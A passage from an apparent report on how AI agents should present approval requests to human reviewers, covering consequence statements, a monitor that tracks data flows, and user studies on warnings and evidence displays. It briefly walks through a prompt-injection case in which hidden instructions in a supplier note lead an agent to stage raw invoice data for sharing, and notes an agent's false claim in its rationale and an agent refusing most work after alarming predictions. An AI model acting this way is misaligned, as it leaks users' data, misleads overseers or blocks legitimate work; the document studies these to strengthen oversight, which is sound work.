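The statement is two sentences long. It gives the likely reason to refuse first, and each claim that somebody might doubt has a letter that opens the evidence for it. It doesn't say "hand-edited" because the harness hasn't established that anyone edited the files. The harness has established only that the build doesn't produce them and that Git has no copy, which is enough to make a careful person look.

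The last two lines list the gaps, including the backups that would make the deletion much less serious than it sounds in the first sentence.

### Cumulative violations

In the disk-space example, everything the harness needs is on the disk when the agent asks. But some actions, called cumulative violations, look acceptable alone and break the user's instructions only when combined with the agent's earlier steps.

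There is such an earlier step in the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues, in which an agent asks to send an auditor raw invoice data instead of summary totals. One of the suppliers' notes contains hidden instructions (a common attack known as prompt injection), and after reading it the agent copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The later request to send that file looks acceptable because the user allowed both the tool and the recipient. Trying to send the file to a stranger would have been a local violation, which a reviewer can recognise from the call itself.

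Hossain and colleagues designed the Cumulative Consent Ledger to catch both kinds. It has a recorder that the agent can't change, a tracker that follows data from file to file, and a monitor that compares each proposed action with the user's instructions. It never uses the agent's account of its past actions.

For each step, the recorder saves the operation, its actual arguments, the files or other resources involved, the effects it observed, and references to where the data came from. From these events, the tracker builds a graph that links files and people. A link can mean that one file was derived from another, that it is a copy, or that somebody gained access to it. When the agent writes a new file, the tracker applies this rule:

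ancestry(new file) ⊇ ancestry(input 1) ∪ ancestry(input 2) ∪ … ∪ ancestry(input *k*)

The new file inherits the ancestry of everything the agent read to make it. `report.csv` therefore has the raw invoices in its ancestry, and so would a renamed or compressed copy. To be cautious, the rule keeps an input in the ancestry even if none of its text ended up in the new file.

Knowing that a file came from the raw invoices isn't enough to tell whether sharing it breaks the instruction. The user wants the auditor to have a file of summary totals, which the agent also calculates from those invoices. The monitor therefore also checks how the agent derived the file, because the instruction rules out copying rows but allows adding them up.

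Before an important action, the monitor checks whether it has all the records it needs, and returns "unknown" if it doesn't. If it does, it works out what the action would do given everything recorded so far, and returns "violation" or "allowed". This order prevents the monitor from returning "allowed" when it has detected a missing record. With only two verdicts, it would have to treat gaps either as safe, which would let violations through, or as violations, which would raise false alarms and hide the fact that missing records caused them.

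### What the reviewer sees in the ledger

The ledger's display follows four design principles. The first is to restate the user's intent, so the request opens with the user's original instruction, word for word. People can then judge the action against that instruction without relying on memory.

The second is to make each review apply only to the exact action reviewed. The tool, file and recipient come from the recorder, and the system checks the action again if any of them changes after the review.

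The third is to write the consequence by joining the earlier steps to the pending one in a single statement. In the invoice example, the reviewer reads that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give it to the auditor. An ordinary log would also contain both facts, but several lines apart, so the reviewer would have to notice the connection. The statement appears directly above the buttons and doesn't call the action a violation. The reviewer compares it with the instruction at the top.

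The fourth is to keep every claim checkable. The ledger highlights the events behind the statement, lets the reviewer open them, and shows where evidence is missing.

The disk-space request above follows the same principles, although its evidence comes mostly from a test build instead of a history. It goes slightly further by putting the effect that conflicts with the instruction first. The harness selects that effect, and a mistake would draw attention to the wrong folders.

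### How well the monitor finds consequences

A statement can't include a consequence that the monitor missed, so Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor without human reviewers. They used 120 points in scripted tasks where the next action would break the user's instructions, and 120 matching points where it wouldn't. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing.

The monitor detected 107 of the 120 violations (89.2%), returned "unknown" for 6 and missed 7. It found 38 of the 40 local violations (95.0%) and 69 of the 80 cumulative ones (86.2%). It wrongly flagged 5 of the 120 acceptable actions and returned "unknown" for 2. The 7 misses matter most for a consequence statement, because a reviewer would read an ordinary description of an action that should be refused.

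They then removed parts of the monitor or made its job harder:

| Version of the test | Cumulative violations detected, out of 80 | False alerts, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Full monitor | 69 (86.2%) | 5 |
| No links between files and their sources | 48 (60.0%) | 6 |
| No cumulative state, so no memory of earlier steps | 16 (20.0%) | 3 |
| No comparison with the user's instructions | 30 (37.5%) | 15 |
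| Attacks adapted to the monitor in advance | 60 (75.0%) | 5 |
| Partial records | 51 (63.8%) | 8 |

The fall to 20.0% is good evidence that checking each action alone can't find most violations of this kind, however carefully the check is written. Without the user's instructions, the monitor could only look for actions that are sensitive in general, and it missed more violations and raised three times as many false alerts.

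Partial records are probably closest to what a real product would have, since many tools don't report everything they do. With these records, detection fell to 63.8%. Blocking every "unknown" also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed to 76.7%, compared with at least 83.3% when the records were complete. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the unknowns to a person instead and telling them what evidence is missing. That seems a better use of a reviewer than asking about actions the monitor can already decide.

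These percentages come from only 24 attack templates, each with five scripted variants, so they are less precise than percentages from 120 unrelated attacks. Violations also made up half the test, so a larger share of the alerts were correct than would be if violations were rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 actions are violations and the monitor has the same error rates. It would flag about 18 of the violations and about 41 of the 980 acceptable actions, so fewer than a third of its alerts would be correct. This is another reason to show the reviewer the evidence along with the warning.

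### How far downstream to go

Nearly every action has further effects, so a statement of its consequences has to leave some out. Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem when defining an action's impact. Even opening an app leaves data that may change what the app recommends later, but nobody would want to be asked to approve that.

In the coupon example, a reasonable place to stop might be "Deletes coupons that haven't expired." The edit changes what `days_between` returns, which makes the nightly job delete coupons that customers could still use. That may lead to complaints, which may reduce sales. The deletion is the first effect the owner would object to and the last one a dry run can confirm. "Changes a date calculation" stops too early to mention it, while "May reduce sales" describes an effect that the harness can't test and the owner can work out anyway.

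A workable rule is to follow the chain until it reaches an effect that somebody would object to or couldn't undo, but to stop before any link that depends on guesswork. If the evidence runs out first, the statement should give the last confirmed effect and name the open question. In the disk-space request, the open question is whether the shop uses the files under `vendor/`. If it does, deleting them could break its maps or charts, but the harness would have to test the site to find out.

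A designer could use a language model to predict the rest of the chain. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well seven models did this on recorded agent sessions from office-style tasks and simulated housework. The models were often fairly good at judging the next action, but many missed a larger share of the risks in later ones. Their overall accuracy sometimes stayed high even so, because most steps carried no risk and "no risk" was usually the right answer. Designers who use these predictions should therefore measure the share of real dangers the model finds, separately for each number of steps ahead.

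### Expressing uncertain effects

Zhao and colleagues also looked at what agents did with the predictions. In one session, an agent that received a prediction of zero risk went ahead without checking further. They present this as an illustration, and it concerns an agent, not a person, but a reviewer could easily react the same way to "no problems found". A statement should name what the harness checked, as in "no other copy in Git", so the reviewer can see what it didn't check.

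Vague warnings have the opposite fault, because they could make a reviewer too cautious. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the content of the predictions with irrelevant text, one agent's safety score rose by 3.5 points out of 100, but its task completion score fell by 10.5. When they gave it the opposite predictions, its safety score reached 90.1 and its completion score fell to 13.7. The agent became safer by doing less, which is a poor way to make it safe. A warning such as "This may have serious consequences" could likewise make a human reviewer refuse more of everything.

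When an effect is uncertain, stating what it depends on is usually better than softening the verb. A reviewer can estimate the loss from "Deletes the orders database; the newest backup found is 9 days old", but not from "Might cause data loss". If the harness can determine only a limit, the statement can include that, as in "emails up to 340 customers". A percentage is worth including only if somebody has checked that such percentages are accurate.

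The statement also applies only to the action it describes, so a reviewer who has approved one well-documented deletion has learned little about the next one. Zhao and colleagues ran some actions in an isolated copy first, which gave the agent real results instead of predictions, but it still broke safety rules at later steps.

### Who writes the statement

The agent is the worst placed to write the consequences, even though it already knows the task and writes well. Vallacher, Wegner and Frederick (1987) describe a common view in psychology that people try to steer others towards the meanings they prefer for their own acts. An agent can steer people the same way without any such motive, since a mistaken assumption behind its command will probably carry over into its statement of the consequences, as it does into a rationale. In the tests by Kodathala and colleagues, model reviewers caught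 far more attacks when a trusted program wrote the request than when they read the agent's account.

A second language model doesn't share the agent's history, but it still has to judge which effects matter. Zhang and colleagues asked five models from 2024 to rate the impact of phone actions as minimal, moderate or significant. The best model matched people's ratings 58% of the time, compared with 49% for answering "moderate" every time. It often overestimated the impact, for example by rating the clearing of an already empty calculator history as significant. Current models would surely do better, but a designer should still test for this error, because exaggerating small effects leads people to refuse harmless actions or stop reading the statements.

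It is safest for the harness to collect the facts and choose among them by fixed rules. For common actions, it can put the chosen facts into a template. For unusual ones, a language model can write the sentence from those facts, and the harness can then check that every number, name and claim matches an item of evidence. If something doesn't match, the harness should show the plain list of facts instead. These precautions need not make the agent slow. The ledger's monitor calls no language model, and a check takes a median of 24 milliseconds.

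A trusted program can still be wrong. Suppose the harness copies the whole project folder for its test build, instead of only the files in Git. The three directories under `vendor/` are then already in the copy when the build starts, so the harness finds all 14 afterwards and writes "the build recreates all 14 folders". This is the same false claim the agent made in its rationale, but now it comes from the product, with a letter next to it that opens a real test build. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but incorrect summary could create the misplaced trust that the ledger is meant to prevent. The evidence for each claim should therefore show how the harness got the result as well as the result. A line such as "copied before the build: everything, including 14 `dist` folders" would give an attentive reviewer a chance to see that the test was invalid.

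## Whether consequence statements improve decisions

A correct consequence statement is useful only if it leads reviewers to refuse more harmful actions and still approve the legitimate ones. Hossain and colleagues tested this for the ledger in the same experiment that compared short descriptions with exact arguments. Eighty unpaid volunteers from social media made 960 decisions on tasks of up to 12 steps, and half of the proposed actions broke the user's instructions.

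Each volunteer used one of four interfaces, with 20 people per interface:

- **Description:** a short description of the action.
- **Arguments:** the description and the exact arguments of the tool call.
- **Log:** all of that, plus the user's original instruction and a complete record of the agent's earlier steps in time order.
- **Ledger:** the same facts as the log, with the relevant earlier steps highlighted and a consequence statement above the buttons.

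| | Description | Arguments | Log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe approval rate | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate approval rate | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload score (higher is harder) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

### More facts, then the same facts rearranged

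Unsafe approvals fell from 66 of 120 with the description to 39 with the log, which contains more facts. They fell further to 29 with the ledger, which organises the log's facts better but adds none. So 27 of the 37 prevented approvals came with extra facts, and 10 came with better organisation.

People also found the work more demanding with the log's extra facts, and they took 22 seconds longer over each decision than with the description, more than doubling the time. The ledger saved about five of those seconds but hardly reduced the workload, presumably because people still had to read the evidence.

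The log added the user's instruction and the agent's history together, so the study can't show which helped more. This matters to designers because the instruction takes almost no work to display, while a trustworthy history requires a recorder that the agent can't change.

### How sure the ledger's advantage is

Hossain and colleagues adjusted the comparison between the log and the ledger for task type, task length, decision order, and differences between people and between scenarios. The adjusted difference in unsafe approvals was −7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −19.7 to 3.8. According to their model, the true effect is probably between about 20 fewer and about 4 more unsafe approvals per 100 harmful requests.

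Most of that range favours the ledger, and eight fewer unsafe approvals per 100 harmful requests would be well worth having. That makes the ledger a reasonable design to try, but a designer can't cite this study as proof that consequence statements reduce unsafe approvals. The other comparisons between the ledger and the log are similarly uncertain:

| Ledger compared with log | Adjusted difference | 95% interval |
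|---|---|---|
| Unsafe approvals | −7.9 points | −19.7 to 3.8 |
| Legitimate approvals | −1.7 points | −10.9 to 7.5 |
| Comprehension | +5.1 points | −4.1 to 14.8 |

The interval for time saved, 0.1 to 11.0 seconds, is the only one that excludes zero, and it barely does. It applies to this particular set of scenarios.

People's confidence also matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger. Hossain and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between how sure people were (from 0 to 1) and whether they were right (1) or wrong (0). Someone who is 90% sure scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong, so a lower score is better. The average was 0.210 with the description, 0.164 with the log and 0.143 with the ledger. This is mildly reassuring because some other displays of an agent's work have made people more confident in their mistakes.

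Even if the ledger were certainly better than the chronological log, the consequence statement might not be the reason. The ledger also highlights the relevant steps and puts them next to the pending action, and either change might help without the statement. To isolate the statement's effect, a study would have to add only the statement to the chronological log.

The statements in the experiment were also always correct, so the study provides no evidence about what reviewers do when a statement is wrong or leaves something out. Hossain and colleagues say this needs to be tested next.

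### Where the ledger helped and where it didn't

| Kind of violation | Approved with the log | Approved with the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Visible in the call itself | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Cumulative | 29 of 80 | 22 of 80 |
| In a 12-step task | 20 of 60 | 13 of 60 |
| Dependent on a chain of several steps | 7 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

These groups are small and overlap. A real improvement of ten points could easily fail to appear in 30 decisions, so the last row doesn't prove that the ledger is useless for such chains. It might be, though, if its statements leave out facts that reviewers need. In the invoice example, the statement only has to connect where the attachment came from with who would get it. In a longer chain, the agent might copy the raw rows into a spreadsheet, make charts from the spreadsheet, put the charts in a slide deck and ask to share the deck. "The deck was built from raw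 invoice rows" would be true, but a reviewer might reasonably assume that the charts contain only totals. They would also need to know that the spreadsheet is still embedded in the deck.

For cases like this, Hossain and colleagues suggest a small diagram of how each file led to the next, or a step-by-step account, but they haven't tested either. In the meantime, a designer could name the intermediate file that contains the problem, as in "The deck contains a spreadsheet with 412 raw invoice rows."

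With the ledger, people still approved 7 of the 40 violations they could have recognised from the call itself. A consequence statement doesn't guarantee that someone will compare it with the instruction. Reviewers at work may make that comparison even less often than these volunteers, who spent about 30 seconds on each decision and faced a violation in half of the requests.

The experiment also differs from the disk-space example. Its statements summarised what the agent had already done, whereas the statement about the folders under `vendor/` depends on a test build. None of the four interfaces included results from a dry run, so the study supports that kind of statement only by analogy.

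### Deciding about consequences in advance

If people can judge consequences, they might prefer to decide once which ones they will accept, instead of reading a statement for every action. Yan tested this by comparing the 34 people who decided on every action in the simulated day with two more groups. For one group of 44 people, a language model approved 8 of the actions and referred the other 10 to the user, including all 7 that went beyond the task. The other group, of 35 people, set rules before the day began by choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

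| | Decided every action | Model decided some | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions beyond the task that were blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval of such actions when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who wrote rules blocked the fewest actions that went beyond the task. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who decided every action, with a 95% interval from 8.1 to 32.1. It was also 14.5 points lower than that of the group with the model, but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of requests, but the time saved was too small to distinguish from chance.

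The rules themselves allowed few of the actions that went beyond the task. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask me first", which left the decision for later. Together, the 35 people faced 245 actions beyond the task. Their "never" rules blocked 31, and their "do it automatically" rules let 15 through. They received requests for the other 199 and approved 133.

It is less clear why they approved so many. People who had chosen "never" for a category received no requests about it, so those who did get requests may already have been more permissive. But this can't fully explain it, because 60% of all the actions beyond the task went ahead in the group with rules, compared with 40% among the people who decided every action. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan's data can't confirm this. The comparison is also somewhat uncertain because Yan assigned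 later recruits only to the group with rules, though the result was similar among earlier recruits.

Yan tested whether people can use broad kinds of consequence to set limits in advance. The result doesn't count against consequence statements, because all three groups saw the same description of each action when they received a request. A rule has to cover cases its author hasn't seen. In the simulated day, "delete something" covered moving a promotional email to the trash and deleting a duplicate itinerary, which the task required, as well as permanently deleting an old work timesheet, which it didn't. "Never" would have blocked all three, and "do it automatically" would have allowed them all. A consequence statement describes one action, so the reviewer can approve the first two and refuse the third.

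The same problem arises in the disk-space example. A rule against deletion would stop the agent from freeing any space, but if the rule allowed it, the user would lose the files under `vendor/`. "Ask me first" would produce an approval request, and the user's decision would depend on what the request contained.

Deciding at the moment of approval has a different weakness. By then the action is specific, often looks helpful, and may be the only thing left to approve before the task is finished. Before the simulated day, Yan asked people about similar actions in general terms. Of the 35 who wrote rules, 17 later approved at least one action that matched something they had said the assistant should never do. They may have had good reasons to change their minds in the particular case, or may just have given in.

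In *Exploring decision making with android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*, 157 Android users explained their decisions about app permission requests just after making them, over six weeks. They accepted 84% of requests, and one of their main reasons for accepting or refusing was whether they expected the app to need the permission. People may judge an agent's actions the same way. These actions usually sound like something the task would need, so a consequence statement has to show where an action departs from what the user would expect. Many participants also refused requests because they knew they could change the setting later. An approval request could make refusal just as easy by offering a narrower action, such as deleting only the 11 folders that the build recreates.

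Advance rules work best when one answer suits every case. Both of the private-data actions in Yan's study went beyond the task, so "never" would have blocked them without interfering with the task, yet only 10 of the 35 people chose it. Participants couldn't know that no legitimate case would come up. Yan suggests that a product could notice repeated approvals and ask the user to confirm a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one particular person. That might work, but *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of a stable preference. A product that proposes such a rule should show which past actions the rule would have allowed, including any the user refused.

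### What browser warnings show about wording

Researchers have tested consequence wording on far more people in security warnings than in approval requests. A browser shows a warning when it can't confirm that an encrypted connection leads to the right website, because someone on the network may be intercepting the traffic. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues rewrote this warning for Google Chrome (*Improving SSL Warnings*, 2015). The old text mostly described technical details, in particular a certificate that the computer's operating system didn't trust. They removed the technical terms and warned that attackers might be trying to steal the user's information from the site, such as passwords, messages or credit cards.

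The researchers tested comprehension with one-question surveys, which received 7,537 answers. One question was what might happen to people who ignored the warning while checking their email. Of those shown the new text, 49.2% correctly answered that a hacker might read their email, compared with 37.7% of those shown the old text. The only other option was that their computer might get malware, so even people shown the new text did no better than guessing.

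Another question was which information a hacker could see if the user ignored the warning on Bank of America's website. The right answer was bank statements, and 18% chose it whichever text they saw. Most people thought the hacker could see everything on the list, including documents on their own computer. The new text named some of the information at risk, but people still greatly overestimated how much the hacker could see.

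Felt and colleagues then tested the warning on people using early versions of Chrome. They also put the new text in the old design to separate the effect of the wording from that of the appearance.

| Text | Design | Share of warnings after which users didn't continue |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, with a grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, with a yellow background | 53.3% |

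The wording alone raised the share by 1.2 points, which could easily be chance. The new design made a large difference. It had a bright blue button for going back, and users had to click "Advanced" to find the link for continuing. When Google released the grey version to all users, the share rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later.

Felt and colleagues couldn't tell which warnings came from real attacks and which from badly configured websites, so they don't know whether people made better decisions or just turned back more often. They regarded turning back as a second-best goal for when people don't understand the danger. That is defensible for a warning that most users see once a month or less. But most of an agent's requests are probably legitimate, so using the same design in approval requests, with a large blue "No" button, could stop a lot of useful work.

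The result for wording is discouraging, but it doesn't apply directly to agents either. Chrome showed the same sentence for every website and had no information about whether there was an attacker or what the user kept on the site. A consequence statement for an agent's action can include facts about that action, such as the three folders that the build doesn't recreate. Felt and colleagues suggest making warnings more specific, for instance by showing the user's own Facebook details in a warning about Facebook.

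### Personal examples

In a study of Android apps, Harbach (2014), in *On The Adoption of End-User IT Security Measures*, tried something close to that suggestion. Before a user installed an app, Android normally listed the app's permissions in general terms. Harbach added examples of the user's own information that the app would be able to reach. If an app requested access to photos, for instance, the display could include one of the user's own pictures.

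In a laboratory study and an online study, people stopped ignoring the permission display, paid more attention to its contents, and made more privacy-conscious choices about which apps to install. The examples made people uncomfortable, which seems to be part of why they paid attention.

An approval request could do the equivalent by naming a few things that the user would lose or reveal. "Deletes 3 folders" is specific, but a user might react more strongly to the name of a map file they worked on last week. If an agent wants to share a spreadsheet with 212 people, the request could name one of the nine who are outside the company. The harness can take these names from the same facts as the consequence statement, so it doesn't have to guess.

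Harbach's results may not apply to agents, because people install apps only occasionally, whereas an agent may ask for approval dozens of times a day, and people might soon get used to seeing their own files. A more privacy-conscious choice also isn't necessarily a better one. Someone who refuses a useful, trustworthy photo editor because the display included a family picture has become more cautious without judging the app more accurately.

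### Alarm and blanket refusal

A serious objection to describing consequences vividly is that people may refuse any request that makes the loss feel real, whether or not the action is acceptable.

A warning can change what people do without helping them understand the risk. *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation (2020)* compared a full-page warning with a less intrusive one, using two groups of 20 people who each saw their warning twice. People continued past the full-page warning 18 times out of 40, compared with 33 out of 40 for the other. All 20 people shown the full-page warning noticed it, but 7 of them took it for a sign of a virus or some other threat and quickly went back without reading the text. Those 7 would probably have gone back whatever the warning was about.

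The ledger study is evidence that people can be told about consequences without becoming alarmed and refusing actions indiscriminately. Unsafe approvals were about 31 points lower with the ledger than with the simplest interface, while legitimate approvals were only about 6 points lower. If people had merely been alarmed, they would have refused far more of the legitimate actions. The comparison between the ledger and the log is less certain, because its interval includes a loss of up to 10.9 points in legitimate approvals. The ledger's statements were also deliberately plain, so the study doesn't show how more vivid ones would affect decisions.

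Frightening language seems a poor choice. *ChatIDS (2023)*, a paper on using AI to explain security alerts to non-experts, reviews earlier research and reports that trying to make people afraid of cyberattacks hasn't worked. It recommends brief, non-technical messages that cover the risk, the consequences, how they would affect the user personally and what to do about it. Felt and colleagues followed much of the same advice and found that parts of it conflict, because a short, simple message can't also explain everything at risk. An approval request can ease this conflict by keeping the statement short and putting the details one click away.

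Reviewers may also respond to information that an action is safe. Campus Technology's *For Mobile Users, Positive Safety Messages More Effective Than Security Warnings* (2014) reports experiments in which people choosing apps paid more attention to safety information than to risk information. The researchers suspected that safety ratings fit better with the other information people look at, such as user ratings and download counts. In an approval request, a specific fact such as "the build recreates these 11 folders" gives people a reason to approve a harmless deletion, just as the fact about the other three folders gives them a reason to refuse.

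A sensible compromise is to use personal examples only when the user can't reverse a loss or when information would reach someone new. In the disk-space request, the harness could name a recently changed file in each of the three folders under `vendor/` and describe the other 11 folders only as a group. If it also listed familiar file names from those 11, a harmless clean-up would look as painful as a harmful one.

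## Combining a summary with the evidence behind it

Naming a few familiar files helps a reviewer recognise a loss, but a careful reviewer may also want to see the other paths, the command and the test build. Showing all of this at once makes the three folders under `vendor/` harder to spot, while hiding most of it behind a click means many reviewers will never see it. A designer has to decide what to show first, what to show on demand, and how a reviewer gets from a claim to its evidence.

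*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a common arrangement in which a plain-language summary appears on top, with a coloured mark for reversibility (green for easily undone, red for irreversible) and buttons to approve, reject or modify the action. The agent's reasons and earlier steps go in an expandable panel. The experiments closest to this design suggest that such layers can save reviewers a little time without helping them catch more errors.

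### Three summaries of an agent's finished work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. Magentic-UI displays a trace, a record of the agent's plan, actions and screenshots.

The researchers first watched people use the ordinary trace while the agent worked on several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three people noticed.

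The researchers then compared three shorter summaries of the agent's finished work. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A cited text justified the answer in prose, with underlined phrases that opened screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for the answer, each ticked or unticked, and the agent's assumptions. Participants judged three answers with each type of summary, and two of the three answers were wrong.

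| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 427 s |
| Cited text | 52% | 83% | 294 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 542 s |

The percentages for wrong answers match 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, so each summary in the ranking beat the next by only three judgements. Each summary was also tested on different tasks, and the specification may have had errors that were easier to spot. People spent longest with it and went back to the full trace more often, which could explain its lead. These results are a reason to try a specification, but they don't show how much it helps.

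### The combined interface

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues next placed a specification below the full trace and linked each requirement and assumption to the matching text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong, and this time the researchers balanced the tasks between the two interfaces.

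| | Ordinary trace | Combined interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The small gain in accuracy looks less useful when split by type of answer. The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The whole gain came from two right answers that people rejected with the ordinary trace. If these had been approval requests, people would still have approved 46% of the unsafe ones, while their approval of legitimate ones would have risen from 92% to 100%.

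People's confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. With the ordinary trace, they were 1.4 points more confident when accepting a right answer than when accepting a wrong one, but with the combined interface they were about equally confident in both cases.

With only 12 people, these results are all very uncertain. The researchers report each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

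| Combined interface compared with the ordinary trace | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Confidence, all answers | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence, wrong answers that people accepted | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized harm to a large benefit. Only the last interval excludes zero, and it does so barely, based on 22 judgements. The rise in misplaced confidence is therefore not an established effect, but designers should check for it in any new layout.

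### Why a sensible process and green ticks reassure people

In the comparison of summaries, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it can show that the agent sensibly visited an official price page but leave out that it read the wrong row.

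Evidence could reassure people just by being there. One participant accepted a wrong answer because they could see the information they would have relied on. When a claim had several screenshots, some participants didn't look at them all.

In the combined interface, a requirement got a green tick if, according to the trace, the agent had met it, even if the trace was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks added to people's confidence, though they didn't test a version without ticks. A tick makes the agent's report that it filtered by date look like confirmation that the date is right. Similarly, a hurried reviewer could read a green mark for "easy to undo" as "safe".

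Assumptions seem to work differently, because they show where the agent decided something the user had left open. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed the family didn't live in Washington State, which affected the price. Only two of the 12 people using the ordinary trace noticed. If the screen had listed that assumption, users could have checked it quickly.

There is little direct evidence for this. Two participants used the assumptions to find errors, and the study did not test the assumptions separately from the requirements. A list of assumptions can also be incomplete, though the harness could find some of the missing ones by comparing the call with the instruction. For example, the disk-space command contains the name `dist`, which the user never mentioned.

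### From finished answers to pending actions

These studies apply only partly to approving actions in advance. Participants had a browser, and many checked the answer by redoing the task. People can't check a proposed deletion that way unless a dry run is possible. Participants also took almost four minutes per answer, much longer than most people would spend on an approval request. And the researchers wrote the annotations by hand, whereas a product would have to generate them and would make some mistakes.

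A pending action may be easier to review in one respect, because the reviewer judges one effect instead of a long search. Reviewers will probably still tend to trust a sensible process, since that tendency doesn't depend on when the review takes place.

Hossain and colleagues' test of the ledger is closer to the real situation, because people used the ledger to decide on actions that hadn't happened yet. However, its advantage over a plain log is uncertain.

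### Whether people open the details

Two experiments measured how often people look at evidence that is one click away, and they got very different answers.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. Participants clicked on at least one source in about 26% of cases where the AI's answer included links. When the AI's answer was wrong, those who clicked got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Part of that gap may exist because more careful people click more.

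In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Two evidence documents were collapsed in the same window as the verdict. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened neither. Warren and colleagues think it helped that people didn't have to leave the page. Participants also had up to five minutes per claim, which encouraged checking.

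Adding an explanation to the verdict and certainty score reduced the share of people who opened all the documents from 83% to 55–57%. People who saw an explanation didn't accept more wrong verdicts, perhaps because the explanations pointed to specific passages in the evidence. An agent's rationale may not point to specific passages, which is another reason to keep it collapsed.

Even a 64% opening rate is too low for a panel containing a fact that decides the answer. Suppose the `vendor/` folders appear only in a panel, and three-quarters of the people who open it refuse the command. About 20% of all reviewers would then refuse because of the panel if 26% opened it, and 48% would if 64% opened it. A panel should therefore contain only evidence that helps reviewers confirm or question what they have already read.

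An interface can usually fold many of an agent's steps under the summary. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 recorded sessions of web agents and found that, on average, a person needed only 3.1 of a session's 12.3 steps to verify the answer. The rest included page loads, failed attempts and abandoned searches. Their system picks out pages for verifying the answer and opens them with the agent's filters and search terms still in place. In a study with 14 people, it reduced time and effort on the tasks that people completed correctly. But it found only 86.3% of the pages needed, so a designer who folds steps automatically should keep the full record available.

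### Linking each claim to its evidence

Linking each phrase of a summary to its source can help people answer questions correctly even when the summary is wrong. In *Traceable Text* (2024), people answered questions about medical notes using GPT-4 summaries, some of which contained errors. One version linked each phrase of the summary to the matching passage in the note. When the summary contained an error, people answered correctly 70% of the time with the links and 12.5% without them. The links also reduced the time people took from 2.9 minutes to 1.8, and didn't significantly change their confidence.

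The combined interface for Magentic-UI also had links, but people accepted just as many wrong answers. This is likely because the links followed the agent's own reasoning, so they mostly led to pages that appeared to support it, and never to pages the agent hadn't visited. In contrast, the medical questions directed people to a particular claim, and the link took them to the passage that contradicted it.

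A link in an approval request should therefore open at the part of the evidence that could prove the claim wrong. For the claim about what the build recreates, that part is the comparison between the 14 folders and the build's output, not a message that the build succeeded. The link must also be correct. *Traceable Text* warns that an incorrect link could make a false claim look better supported than it is.

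A display can reveal evidence in stages. The one in *Attribution Gradients* (2025) opens from a claim to an excerpt and then to the excerpt's context, and participants' revisions suggested that they had taken in more than with an ordinary display. A request should also leave out a line such as "Recommended: approve", because people may judge better without a recommendation. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people relied less on the AI and made better decisions when they saw evidence about the possible answers than when they saw a recommendation, though misleading evidence still misled them.

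### What comes first

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people descriptions of four products, followed by an AI summary of the customer reviews and some of the reviews, in either order. The summary changed people's opinions more when it came before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. People rated the reviews as more helpful than the summary and often underestimated how much the summary had swayed them.

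Opinions about a camera or a dog leash have no right answer, so this experiment doesn't show which order leads to better decisions. It does suggest that a mistake in an opening summary will influence people, that they may not realise it, and that evidence can still change their minds afterwards if they read it.

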